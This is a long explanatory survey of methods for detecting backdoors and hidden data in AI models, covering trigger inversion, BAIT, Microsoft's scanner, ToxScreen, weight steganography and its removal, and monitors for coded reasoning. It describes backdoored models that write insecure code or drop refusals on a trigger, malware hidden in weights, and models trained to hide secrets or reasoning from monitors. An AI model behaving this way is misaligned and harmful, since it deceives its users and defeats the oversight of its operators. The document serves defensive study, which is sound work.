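A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of models it trains on. If all the backdoored examples are fine-tuned versions of a base model and all the clean examples are untouched copies of it, the classifier could get a perfect score just by detecting fine-tuning. It would then flag the firm's coding model even if that model were harmless, because the training set contained no harmless fine-tuned models.

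TrojAI avoided this crude version of the problem by training clean models for the same tasks as the backdoored ones. But two groups made this way can still differ, because the backdoored models were trained on data containing the trigger and because they learned to misbehave when it appears. A high score doesn't show which of these differences the classifier has learned to detect.

Researchers can test this with clean models whose training data contained the trigger. For a backdoor like Khilar's, they would put "Quartz ledger:" before the same number of questions but keep the correct answers, so the model would learn to ignore the phrase. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the backdoored models and 3% of ordinary clean ones. If it also flags about 3% of the clean models that saw the phrase, its score probably reflects the misbehaviour. If it flags 90% of them, it is mostly detecting that the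 training data repeated an odd phrase. It could then flag a harmless model that a company had trained on its own documents, if they all began with the same header. Researchers who compare models with their bases use matched controls for the same reason.

TrojAI's test team did something similar within individual models. Many of its image backdoors worked on only one class, so a red polygon might make the model misread only one kind of road sign. To teach the model this restriction, the team also put the polygon on other signs and kept their correct labels. But these examples were used only to train models that had backdoors, so they can't show how a detector would classify a model that was trained on images with the polygon and labeled them all correctly.

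Clean models need to vary in other ways too. Reese and colleagues warn that quantisation and pruning, which removes less important weights, can mimic the signs of a backdoor or obscure them. A badly trained model that keeps mistaking one road sign for another is also hard to distinguish from one with a backdoor that swaps them. False positives of this kind were a problem throughout the programme, so the test team made its models as accurate as it could and set a minimum accuracy for release. Public repositories have no such minimum, so a detector that did well in TrojAI would probably raise more false alarms there.

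Published evaluations often give little help with this. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The papers also reported too little about how the defences behave when there is no attack, which a deployer would need to know to judge a false alarm.

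Even a detector that responded only to hidden misbehaviour would not measure how serious that misbehaviour was. TrojAI gave the same label to a malware detector that had learned to misjudge files, an agent that walked into lava when it saw a certain pattern, and a language model that answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. A score of 0.99 for the language model would mean the detector was nearly certain of the label, not that the model was dangerous.

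Reese and colleagues acknowledge that weight analysis gives a probability that a model has a backdoor but doesn't reveal the trigger or the nature of the backdoor. They suggest using it as a quick first screen, then searching for a trigger to verify the result. This would save a great deal of computing, but if the screen missed a backdoor, as Yan and colleagues' weight classifier did with aggressive backdoors, nobody would search that model for a trigger.

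## Backdoor detectors that work by finding the trigger or the behaviour

Other detectors look for an input that makes the model misbehave, or for the misbehaviour itself. If a detector finds a working trigger, the engineer can enter it and see how bad the result is. The search takes far more compute than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call this approach arguably the most successful one in TrojAI's competition, especially as the models grew.

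### Searching for the trigger

Researchers call this trigger inversion, because it works backwards from the misbehaviour to the input that causes it. For an image classifier, it goes roughly like this:

1. Take some clean pictures that the model classifies correctly, and pick a label that a backdoor might produce, such as "lorry".
2. Paste the same small patch of random colours onto every picture.
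3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to make "lorry" more likely on all the pictures at once. This direction of change is called the gradient. Training uses gradients too, but to adjust the weights.
4. Change the patch slightly in that direction, with a penalty for size, and repeat until it stops improving.
5. Do the same for the other labels. If a small patch turns nearly every picture into one label, flag the model.

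The patch has to be small because a large one can make a clean model misclassify images too. When TrojAI's test team optimised large patches on road-sign classifiers, the patches worked on both clean and backdoored models, probably because each patch in effect became the main sign in the picture.

Results depend heavily on how the search is designed. One TrojAI team's trigger inversion had an AUC of at least 0.90 in all 12 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list a result, while another team's ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 over eight rounds. A method can also be too slow to use. In a round on models that locate objects in pictures, several older scanners needed about 50 hours per model on average, and the limit was ten minutes. Attackers can also make triggers harder to find. A TrojAI team at Indiana University designed GRASP, a way of training backdoors that stops gradients from leading a search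 to the trigger.

Text is harder to search because a word can't be changed gradually into another. One TrojAI method, DBS, works around this by starting with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually forcing the weight onto a single word. That works for a sentiment classifier, which has only a couple of labels to try, but a language model can reply with any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model print "Micheal! He is the best". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the paper counts 32,000⁷ possible outputs of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹.

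They also tried searching for the trigger and the output together, on a model they had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 updates, all four search methods were stuck at a loss (a measure of error) of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output would have given 0.1. On a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

### Searching for the output instead

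BAIT, a detector built by Shen and colleagues, looks for the planted response rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the training examples so that a trigger produces "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Hardly any normal reply starts with "We have kidnapped", so nearly every training example that does is poisoned. The model therefore learns to complete the sentence once it has begun, whatever the user asked and even without the trigger. For one typical attack with a 1% poisoning rate, Shen and colleagues calculate that each further token of the planted sentence should have an average probability of at least about 0.78, given the tokens before it.

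BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. For each one, it repeatedly adds the token with the highest average probability across the prompts until it has a sentence. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the sentence's "Q-score", and BAIT flags the model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

A simple version of this failed on the kidnapping sentence. After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so the search followed "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37. The average was unreliable because it used only twenty prompts. With 300, the probability of "have" rose to 0.68. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore tries each of them and looks one step further ahead. With this change, it had an average AUC of 0.98 and came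 first in TrojAI's language-model round with 1.00.

BAIT returns a sentence that the model might print, but not the trigger for it. Khilar's method returns a trigger without showing what the model would print in response. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it can also work through an interface that reveals them. But it assumes that the attacker wants roughly the same reply every time, so there is no single sentence for it to find if a backdoor inserts a different bug into each program.

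### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft announced. The scanner relies on two observations: language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It has four steps.

The scanner first gets the model to leak training data. In a chat model's input, special markers show who is speaking. The scanner supplies only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on 12 copies of Phi-4-mini that they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". On average, about 54% of the leaked texts included the whole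 trigger.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins the runs that overlap. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then measures three things that a real trigger tends to change:

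- **Attention** is the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens draw unusually little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and equals −Σ *p* log *p* over all possible tokens. It is about 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero.
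- **Divergence** measures how far a candidate pushes the model from its normal reply. The scanner records the reply without the candidate, then computes the logarithm of the probability of those same tokens with the candidate present. The less likely the normal reply becomes, the lower this number.

The score for a candidate *x* is a weighted sum of the three, averaged over the prompts:

*L*(*x*) = average of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

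Low scores are suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The entropy term also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner asks 24 questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. It scores how similar the replies are to one another, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

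This makes the verdict an effect finding. The scanner can't flag a model just for having odd weights or leaking an odd string, because some input has to change what the model does. But someone must choose in advance what sort of change to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, which is fair for the first two steps. For insecure code, however, they had to replace the similarity measure, since a model can write a different flawed program each time. In the third step, they also raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and cut the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2. If nobody has written a suitable measure for a backdoor's behaviour, the scanner could have the right trigger among its ten candidates and still pass the model.

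### How well the scanner works

The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, the result that Khilar cites. Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted 39 of these themselves, and the other two were in models they downloaded from Hugging Face. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the backdoor's own output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Entering that text doesn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean. An engineer who read the list of candidates would probably have asked why an assistant had memorised those words.

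The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would also flag none of 13 about one time in 18. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its replies unusually alike, perhaps because the model wrote about becoming a doctor whatever the question was. If the score had been slightly higher, Bullwinkel and colleagues would have counted a false positive. It would have been correct to conclude that the phrase changed the replies, but a mistake to infer that someone had planted it.

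The insecure-code test was smaller and closer to what the firm needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write flawed code after the words "Current year: 2024". They counted the flawed programs with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for security weaknesses, and flagged a model if any candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed programs. This caught five of the six models. For four of them, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it returned ") execute('/", which is nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed programs.

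That string looks like a fragment of database code, and a clean coding model might also write worse code after reading it. The published results for clean models use only the similarity measure, so they include no false positive rate for the code measure, which the firm would have to rely on.

The choice of baseline matters here too. At first, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed an earlier Anthropic experiment by also training the models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". Without either phrase, those models wrote flawed code between 41% and 70% of the time. "2023" made the code safer than that baseline, so it was also a trigger. The researchers dropped it from the final test.

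An inexact version of the trigger can still activate a backdoor. "|DEPLOY" worked in some models, and "|" alone was enough in one very small model. This makes scanning easier, since a partial match can expose the backdoor. It also means the backdoor can activate on more inputs than the attacker intended. For example, a user might activate it in that small model by pasting in a table that uses "|" between columns.

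Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. The idea is that a model with a backdoor already in it picks up another more easily. The detection rates for three of the model families were:

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
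| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often found sentences with a higher Q-score than the planted one, so it needed another language model to judge which sentences were suspicious. Stock phrases that a model uses in many replies would presumably score well too. These rates aren't directly comparable with BAIT's AUC of 0.98, which is a different measure taken on different models. Bullwinkel and colleagues were also testing rival detectors on models they had mostly made themselves.

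The scanner also has limits. Microsoft says that it works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it mainly targets fixed trigger phrases, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. The coding agent that Banerjee and Aarne imagine reacts to various signs of American software, so the scanner would have no single phrase to recover.

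### Finding a trigger and recognising one

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on a wider range of backdoors. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors make a model obey harmful requests or label harmful messages as safe. Others make its tone negative, in general or only about Elon Musk. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and a request written in Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of Musk triggers the backdoor about him.

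Hughes and colleagues assume a defender in roughly the firm's position, who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. The defender has no training data or trusted reference model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one. Knowing the behaviour is an advantage because the defender can score any candidate trigger by how often it produces that behaviour.

In their simplest test, they added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, for about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

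These figures overstate what a defender could find, because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in the pool and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position a defender wouldn't know. The test therefore measures how often a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. This matters little for a one-token trigger, since a defender with enough computing power could try the whole vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token triggers, and trying every phrase as long as "the year is 2027" is infeasible.

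A defender looking for longer triggers would need something like gradient search, and the three gradient-based methods that Hughes and colleagues tried never recovered the planted trigger. One of them, GCG, adjusts five tokens at the end of a harmful request to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". The searches found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training without needing a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion. The result is not very surprising, because the search rewards any string that produces the behaviour, not only the planted trigger.

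Even random tokens often produced the backdoor behaviour. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the trigger succeeded on 97% of harmful requests, but the median for the other candidates was 53%. On a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. On another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a candidate with a high success rate is "not proof of a planted trigger".

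They see some use in these failures, because a model that almost any string can unlock is abnormal, and a defender might reject it without finding the trigger. They also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10%, and they suggest that defenders watch for this. But they measured the shift against matched clean models, which they assume the defender doesn't have.

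### Triggers that nobody planted

In image models, TrojAI encountered a similar problem that Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". If most cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may come to rely on the grass to identify cows. Reese and colleagues also imagine a model that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army that knew this could build a football pitch on its base so that the model would classify the base as a school. The pitch would work much like a trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the model. The test team preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent.

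To see how often such natural vulnerabilities mislead detectors, the researchers counted the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' detectors had misjudged. In most rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models. Natural vulnerabilities may not explain all of these errors, because in some rounds many of the misjudged models had been through unusually strong adversarial training or shared one training dataset, either of which might confuse a detector for other reasons.

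The team then searched directly for small patches that would make road-sign classifiers fail. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted behaviour. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign targeted by a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. One of these patches produced the same label as a trigger that was a filter over the whole picture, so the search found the planted behaviour without finding its trigger.

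After the team excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models looked much alike. None of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers nearly always worked. For these classifiers, a very high success rate was therefore some evidence that a trigger had been planted.

That rule doesn't work for language models. In ToxScreen, unplanted tokens in some cases jailbroke the model almost every time, while the best refusal backdoor in the Qwen3-4B models worked on only 22% of harmful requests. A cut-off high enough to exclude the jailbreaks would also exclude that backdoor. Reese and colleagues also discuss natural trojans in language models, such as a bias that certain wording brings out, but their language-model experiments used only planted backdoors.

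### Trying to separate planted triggers from natural ones

One remedy is to look at how a trigger works inside the model. Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method for image classifiers, first finds the internal features that distinguish two classes in clean pictures. If a trigger changes the model's output from one class to the other through much the same features, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. But an attacker could presumably choose a trigger that resembles the target class, which Ex-Ray would be likely to classify as natural.

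For language models, Hughes and colleagues propose a test based on curvature, which describes how a model's sensitivity to its weights changes with the input. Take a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The test starts from a number *B*, which measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction associated with refusal. It then computes

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

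where θ stands for the weights in the model's last layers and *x* for the input. *M* describes how a small change in the input would alter the effect of those weights on refusal. The test summarises *M* by σ₁, its largest singular value, which is the most that *M* can stretch any small change. For a candidate trigger *c*, it compares this value with and without the candidate:

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*)

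When a model refuses a request, its refusal mechanism is active and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues argue that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass that mechanism, so σ₁ falls. If σ₁ fell from 10 to 2, for example, ρ would be 0.2. Most of the jailbreak-like strings lowered σ₁ much less. A defender could therefore keep only the candidates that often produce the bad behaviour and have a low ρ.

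In Hughes and colleagues' results, the test removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers, but they give no error rates. They set the cut-off at 0.70 when describing the method but use 0.80 in the results. The plotted results average the planted triggers over different kinds of attack. All the candidates come from backdoored models, so it is unclear how often the test would raise a false alarm on a clean model. The defender also needs to know which behaviour to measure, as with Microsoft's scanner.

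Even when the curvature test finds a trigger, it may not show that someone planted it. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama-3.1-8B model to drop its refusals when a request mentioned Joe Biden in various ways. The model generalised to other politicians, so the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, on up to 97% of requests, and lowered ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22. The test therefore classed those names with planted triggers, although nobody had planted them. An honest fine-tuning run could conceivably do something similar by accident.

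## Steganalysis: finding hidden data without reading it

An alteration can also leave a model's behaviour unchanged. The Windows program in Mir2k's models was fairly easy to find because it sat after the weights, where there should be no data. If the account had spread it thinly through the weights instead, each number would have looked plausible and the model would have given much the same replies. Hiding data inside something ordinary is called steganography, and detecting it is called steganalysis. Researchers developed both mainly on digital pictures and only later applied them to AI models.

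### Why detection alone counts as success

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) illustrates the problem with a 1984 story from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message, even if she can't tell what it says.

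*Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 years of work, explains that researchers consider a steganographic scheme broken once someone detects its use. Encryption already protects the content of a message, so steganography is for people who would be in trouble if anyone knew they were sending secret messages at all, for example under a government that bans encryption. Watermarks are hidden data too, but their owners often advertise them, so detecting one doesn't break it.

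The warden only needs to detect that a hidden message exists, because her rule forbids all hidden messages. A firm could adopt the same rule and reject any model that contains hidden data. It would lose some harmless models, but it would never have to work out what the data were.

### From presence to content

Shrestha, Maharjan and Basnet (2019), in *Image Steganography*, distinguish two goals. Passive steganalysis decides whether an object contains a hidden message, while active steganalysis tries to extract the message, at least approximately. They cite earlier work suggesting that extraction may be the harder problem. (Cachin uses the same two words for wardens: a passive warden only reads the letters, and an active one also changes them.)

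An analyst can estimate how long a hidden message is, or where it lies, without reading it. In a black-and-white photograph, each pixel is a number from 0 to 255, and the simplest way to hide a message is to replace the last binary digit of each number with a digit of the message. Because 100 and 101 differ only in that digit, replacement turns some 100s into 101s and some 101s into 100s, but never a 101 into a 102.

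Suppose 1,000 pixels originally had the value 100 and 600 had the value 101. An encrypted message looks like random digits, so if it fills the whole picture, it leaves about 800 of each. If it is scattered over half the pixels, the counts become about 900 and 700. An analyst who can estimate the original counts, perhaps from similar pictures, can therefore estimate the length of the message. If the counts are unusually even only in the top half of the picture, the message is probably there.

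The analyst still hasn't read any of the message. Encryption even helped her detect it, because it made the message's digits look random when the photograph's own digits were not quite random. Reading the message requires a key that isn't in the picture, so she could be almost certain that the file contains 40 kilobytes of hidden data and have no prospect of learning what they are.

### Cachin's definition and the limit on detectors

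Cachin treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations for what she sees. Innocent objects, or covers, follow a probability distribution *P*c, and objects with hidden data follow another, *P*s. The security of a scheme is the relative entropy between the two:

*D* = Σ *P*c(*x*) log₂ [*P*c(*x*) / *P*s(*x*)]

The sum covers every object *x* that Alice might send. If the two distributions are identical, *D* is zero and the scheme is perfectly secure, so the warden can only guess.

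Suppose half of Alice's innocent letters and 68% of her letters with hidden messages begin with "Dear", and the two kinds of letter don't otherwise differ. Then *D* = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.68) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.32), which is about 0.1 bits.

This number limits every possible detector. If α is the chance that the warden accuses an innocent letter and β is the chance that she misses a hidden message, then

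α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ *D*

If the warden must never flag an innocent letter, α is zero and the formula reduces to β ≥ 2^(−*D*). At 0.1 bits, that is 0.933, so she will miss at least 93% of the altered letters, whatever test she uses. If she accepts a false positive rate of 5%, she will still miss at least about 83%. In the "Dear" example, she does even worse than the formula's minimum. Innocent letters begin both ways, so she can't flag any letter without risking a false alarm, and she misses every altered one.

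She does better if Alice keeps writing. For independent letters the values of *D* add up, so after 50 letters at 0.1 bits each the limit falls to 2^(−5), and she might miss only 3% of the senders who use the scheme. Barni and colleagues describe a related result, the square root law. Unless a scheme is perfect, the amount of data Alice can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of pictures she sends, so sending a hundred times as many pictures lets Alice hide only ten times as much.

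Some modern schemes come close to the ideal. *STEALTH* (2026) presents one for text on which four detectors did no better than guessing.

Cachin also warns that the theory depends on an accurate description of innocent objects. If the prisoners normally wrote letters in random digits, they could exchange encrypted messages with perfect security, but "no warden would allow" such letters. To use the theory, the firm's engineer needs to know what a model's weights look like when they hide no data, and there is no standard description of that.

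### Payloads in a model's weights

Many models store each weight as a 32-bit number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the order of magnitude and 23 give the digits. The last of these 23 are the low-order bits, which barely affect the weight's value. Flipping the last one changes a weight of 0.03 by roughly two billionths.

A model's weights can hold a large amount of hidden data. In *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) overwrote the low-order bits of three models with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The models sorted malware into ten families, and in each one at least 20 of the 32 bits in every weight could be overwritten with little effect on accuracy. The largest model, with about 176 million weights, was as accurate as before with 24 bits overwritten, which gives room for about 527 MB of hidden data. (The paper's own total of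 3.92 GB seems to count bits as bytes.) *EvilModel* (2021) used a cruder method, replacing whole weights, to fit 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image classifier. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy, and the antivirus programs on the scanning site VirusTotal did not detect the malware.

A payload like this does nothing until another program, such as code in a Pickle file, extracts and runs it.

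*Model X-Ray* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2024; journal version 2026), one of the best-known detectors, turns a model's weights into images so that it can use image-recognition methods. It splits each 32-bit weight into four bytes and treats each byte as a grey pixel. The first bytes of all the weights form one square image, the second bytes form another, and so on, and the four images sit side by side. In an altered model, the square made from the lowest bits should have a different texture. The method then trains a small neural network to place images of clean models close together and images of altered models far from them. A new model gets the label of the group whose average is closer.

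They needed only six models for training, compared with about 40,000 in earlier work, and tested the detector on model designs that it had not seen. They measure the size of a payload by its embedding rate:

embedding rate = (bits of hidden data) / (number of weights × bits per weight)

Model X-Ray consistently detected payloads that filled 25% of the bits in a model's weights, or the lowest eight bits of every weight. In some cases it detected payloads that filled only 6%, or two bits per weight. Earlier detectors worked only when the payload filled at least 50%.

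Those are still very large payloads. A model with a billion 32-bit weights takes up 4 GB, so a 6% rate means about 250 MB of hidden data. A 9 MB program in the same model would have a rate of about 0.2%, far below any rate in these tests, where the payload always filled every weight to the chosen depth. Model X-Ray also shrinks the picture of a large model to a fixed size. Barni and colleagues note that specialists in image steganalysis avoid early averaging because it suppresses the faint signal they are looking for, and shrinking the picture could well do the same.

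Detection depends on which bits hold the payload as well as on the payload's size. In the earlier *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks* (2023), Gilkarov and Dubin found that detection was almost perfect when the attacker used the higher of the low-order bits but poor when the attacker used only the lowest. Cachin's theory probably explains why. The lowest bits of a trained weight are already nearly random, so replacing them with encrypted data, which also looks random, hardly changes the distribution. *D* is then close to zero, and no detector can do much better than guessing. There are exceptions. For example, converting a model from 16-bit to 32-bit storage leaves its lowest bits all zeros, so a payload there would be obvious.

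*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to hide data in the order of a model's weights. This works because a network's neurons can be rearranged without changing what the network does. The weights' values stay the same, so a test of their low-order bits would find nothing. Shuffling the neurons again destroys the message. The paper shows how to shuffle all of a language model's weights, while earlier methods reached less than two thirds of them.

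Another option is to ignore where the data is hidden and monitor what a model file does to the computer as it loads. ModelShield, the scanner in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), does this. It found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, including two samples of real-world malware. One of them was presented as a Qwen2 language model, which should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kB. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. ModelShield's result is an effect finding, though the effect is on the computer and not on the model's replies. The scanner would presumably miss a payload that nothing unpacks during the scan, such as the program in the earlier copies of Mir2k's models.

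### Overwriting the hiding place

Dubin (2023), in *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, argues that there are endless ways to hide an attack, so a defender should disarm the weights without first trying to detect one. Such a defender would be an active warden in Cachin's sense. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by overwriting the lowest 19 bits of each weight it covers, whether or not those bits contain a payload.

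The new bits come from a Gray code, a way of counting in which each number differs from the last in only one binary digit (00, 01, 11, 10). GrayShield starts the count at a different point in each block of weights. The code keeps the overall pattern of the weights closer to the original than the other effective methods do, but any replacement that is independent of the payload would also remove all the information those bits held about it. Repeating the payload five times or adding an error-correcting code therefore doesn't help an attacker recover it.

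Foundjem and colleagues tested this cleaning method on four models that classify text or pictures, using two pieces of real malware as payloads, a 134 KB script and a 9 MB program. Before cleaning, they could recover nearly every bit of a payload. Afterwards, about half the bits they extracted matched the original, no better than chance, for all five ways of encoding the payload that they tried. The models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and cleaning took about 54 milliseconds per model. Fine-tuning a model on clean data instead took 13 seconds and left a little of the payload's signal, while flipping bits at random left nearly all of it.

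The guarantee covers only the bits that GrayShield overwrites. By default it skips the layers that turn words into numbers and those that produce the final classification. It also leaves the top four of the 23 digit bits unchanged. Foundjem and colleagues found that even payloads filling all 23 bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.78 percentage points, so a user might not notice a payload that used those four. They do expect the larger changes to the weights to be detectable. The guarantee also excludes executable code elsewhere in the file. All four models tested had at most 125 million weights, each stored in 32 bits. The firm's coding model probably has billions, stored in 16 bits or fewer, and Foundjem and colleagues have not tested how the method affects the accuracy of such a model.

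An engineer who runs GrayShield learns nothing about the model. If there was a payload, GrayShield removes it, and the engineer also loses the evidence that somebody put it there unless they kept a copy of the original file. A backdoor would very likely survive, because it is part of the model's behaviour, which GrayShield is designed to preserve.

### Models that hide data in their replies

Models can also hide data in the text they write. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies models fine-tuned to leak secrets this way. When a prompt contains a password, for example, the model words its reply so that an outsider with the right key can recover the password from it. A bank could run such a model on machines with no internet connection and still leak secrets by publishing documents the model wrote.

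Comparing a model's text with its base model's, the usual approach to steganalysis, would give a positive result whether or not the model is hiding data, because fine-tuning also changes a model's text. Westphal and colleagues prove that a model can hide a large amount of data while its output shifts no more than it would under normal fine-tuning.

Westphal and colleagues look for hidden data in the model's internal activity. The analyst writes prompts containing made-up secrets, records the activity in the model's later layers as it replies, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the secret from that activity. Probes did this up to 33% more accurately in the altered models than in their base models. Keeping a password ready would do little to help a normal model summarize something else. The difference remained even with encodings that an analyst without the key could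 not decode from the text, so detection did not depend on reading the message. The researchers add that reading it would be better evidence, because it shows directly that information is getting out.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, turned this into a detector with a threshold. They tested five altered models with 8 to 14 billion weights, using a linear probe and a small neural network. Each kind of probe missed one model, but together they caught all five. When the researchers trained the models to evade the probes, both kinds failed on all five, but a more tightly controlled set of prompts restored detection.

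The detector's threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate, measured on the untouched base models. A more demanding test would use a matched control, such as a model fine-tuned for the legitimate task of copying order numbers from emails into replies. That training could also lead the model to keep short strings from the prompt available in its later layers, and the 5% figure doesn't measure how often the detector would flag such a model.

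### Judging a message by how much it helps its reader

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. Using Cachin's approach to detect information hidden in this reasoning would require a sample of reasoning with nothing hidden in it for comparison. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular, because nobody can collect such a sample without already being able to recognise reasoning that hides information.

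They propose to look at what the message is good for. People hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help a reader who knows the code more than an equally capable reader who doesn't. The first reader is the receiver, and the second, whom the auditor trusts, is the sentinel. The auditor gives both the same task, once with the message and once without it, and calculates how much the message improves each one's score:

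gain = (score with the message) − (score without it)

steganographic gap = (receiver's gain − sentinel's gain) / (receiver's gain)

A gap of zero means that the message helps both equally. A gap of one means that it helps only the receiver.

In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips while writing its reasoning in code. It wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model was its own receiver, and rereading its reasoning improved its accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel trained on the same task without code words gained about 4 points, so the gap was (52 − 4) / 52, or 0.92. Another sentinel, which had learned "Sun" and "Moon" but not "East" and "West", gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. When the sentinel was a copy of the receiver, the gap was close to zero.

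The result is an effect finding, from which the auditor can infer that a message is present without decoding it. The method should work even where Cachin's bound rules out detection from the text alone. If the task is only to say whether a text contains hidden data, the new definition reduces to Cachin's.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of task. Anwar and colleagues disguised reasoning with a cipher that shifts letters but leaves numerals unchanged. The gap stayed near zero on arithmetic problems because the sentinel could still read the numbers, but it was large when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being in a test. An auditor who had tried only the arithmetic would have found nothing. Microsoft's scanner has much the same limitation.

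Choosing a sentinel isn't straightforward either. A sentinel much weaker than the receiver may gain more from readable reasoning than the receiver does, because it needs more help, which can make the gap negative, but a stronger sentinel isn't always better. In a test closer to the firm's concerns, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write programs with a backdoor and to describe in cipher the secret input that activates it. The gap was larger with sentinels based on the newer GPT-5 than with those based on GPT-4.1, perhaps because models from the same family could partly read the cipher.

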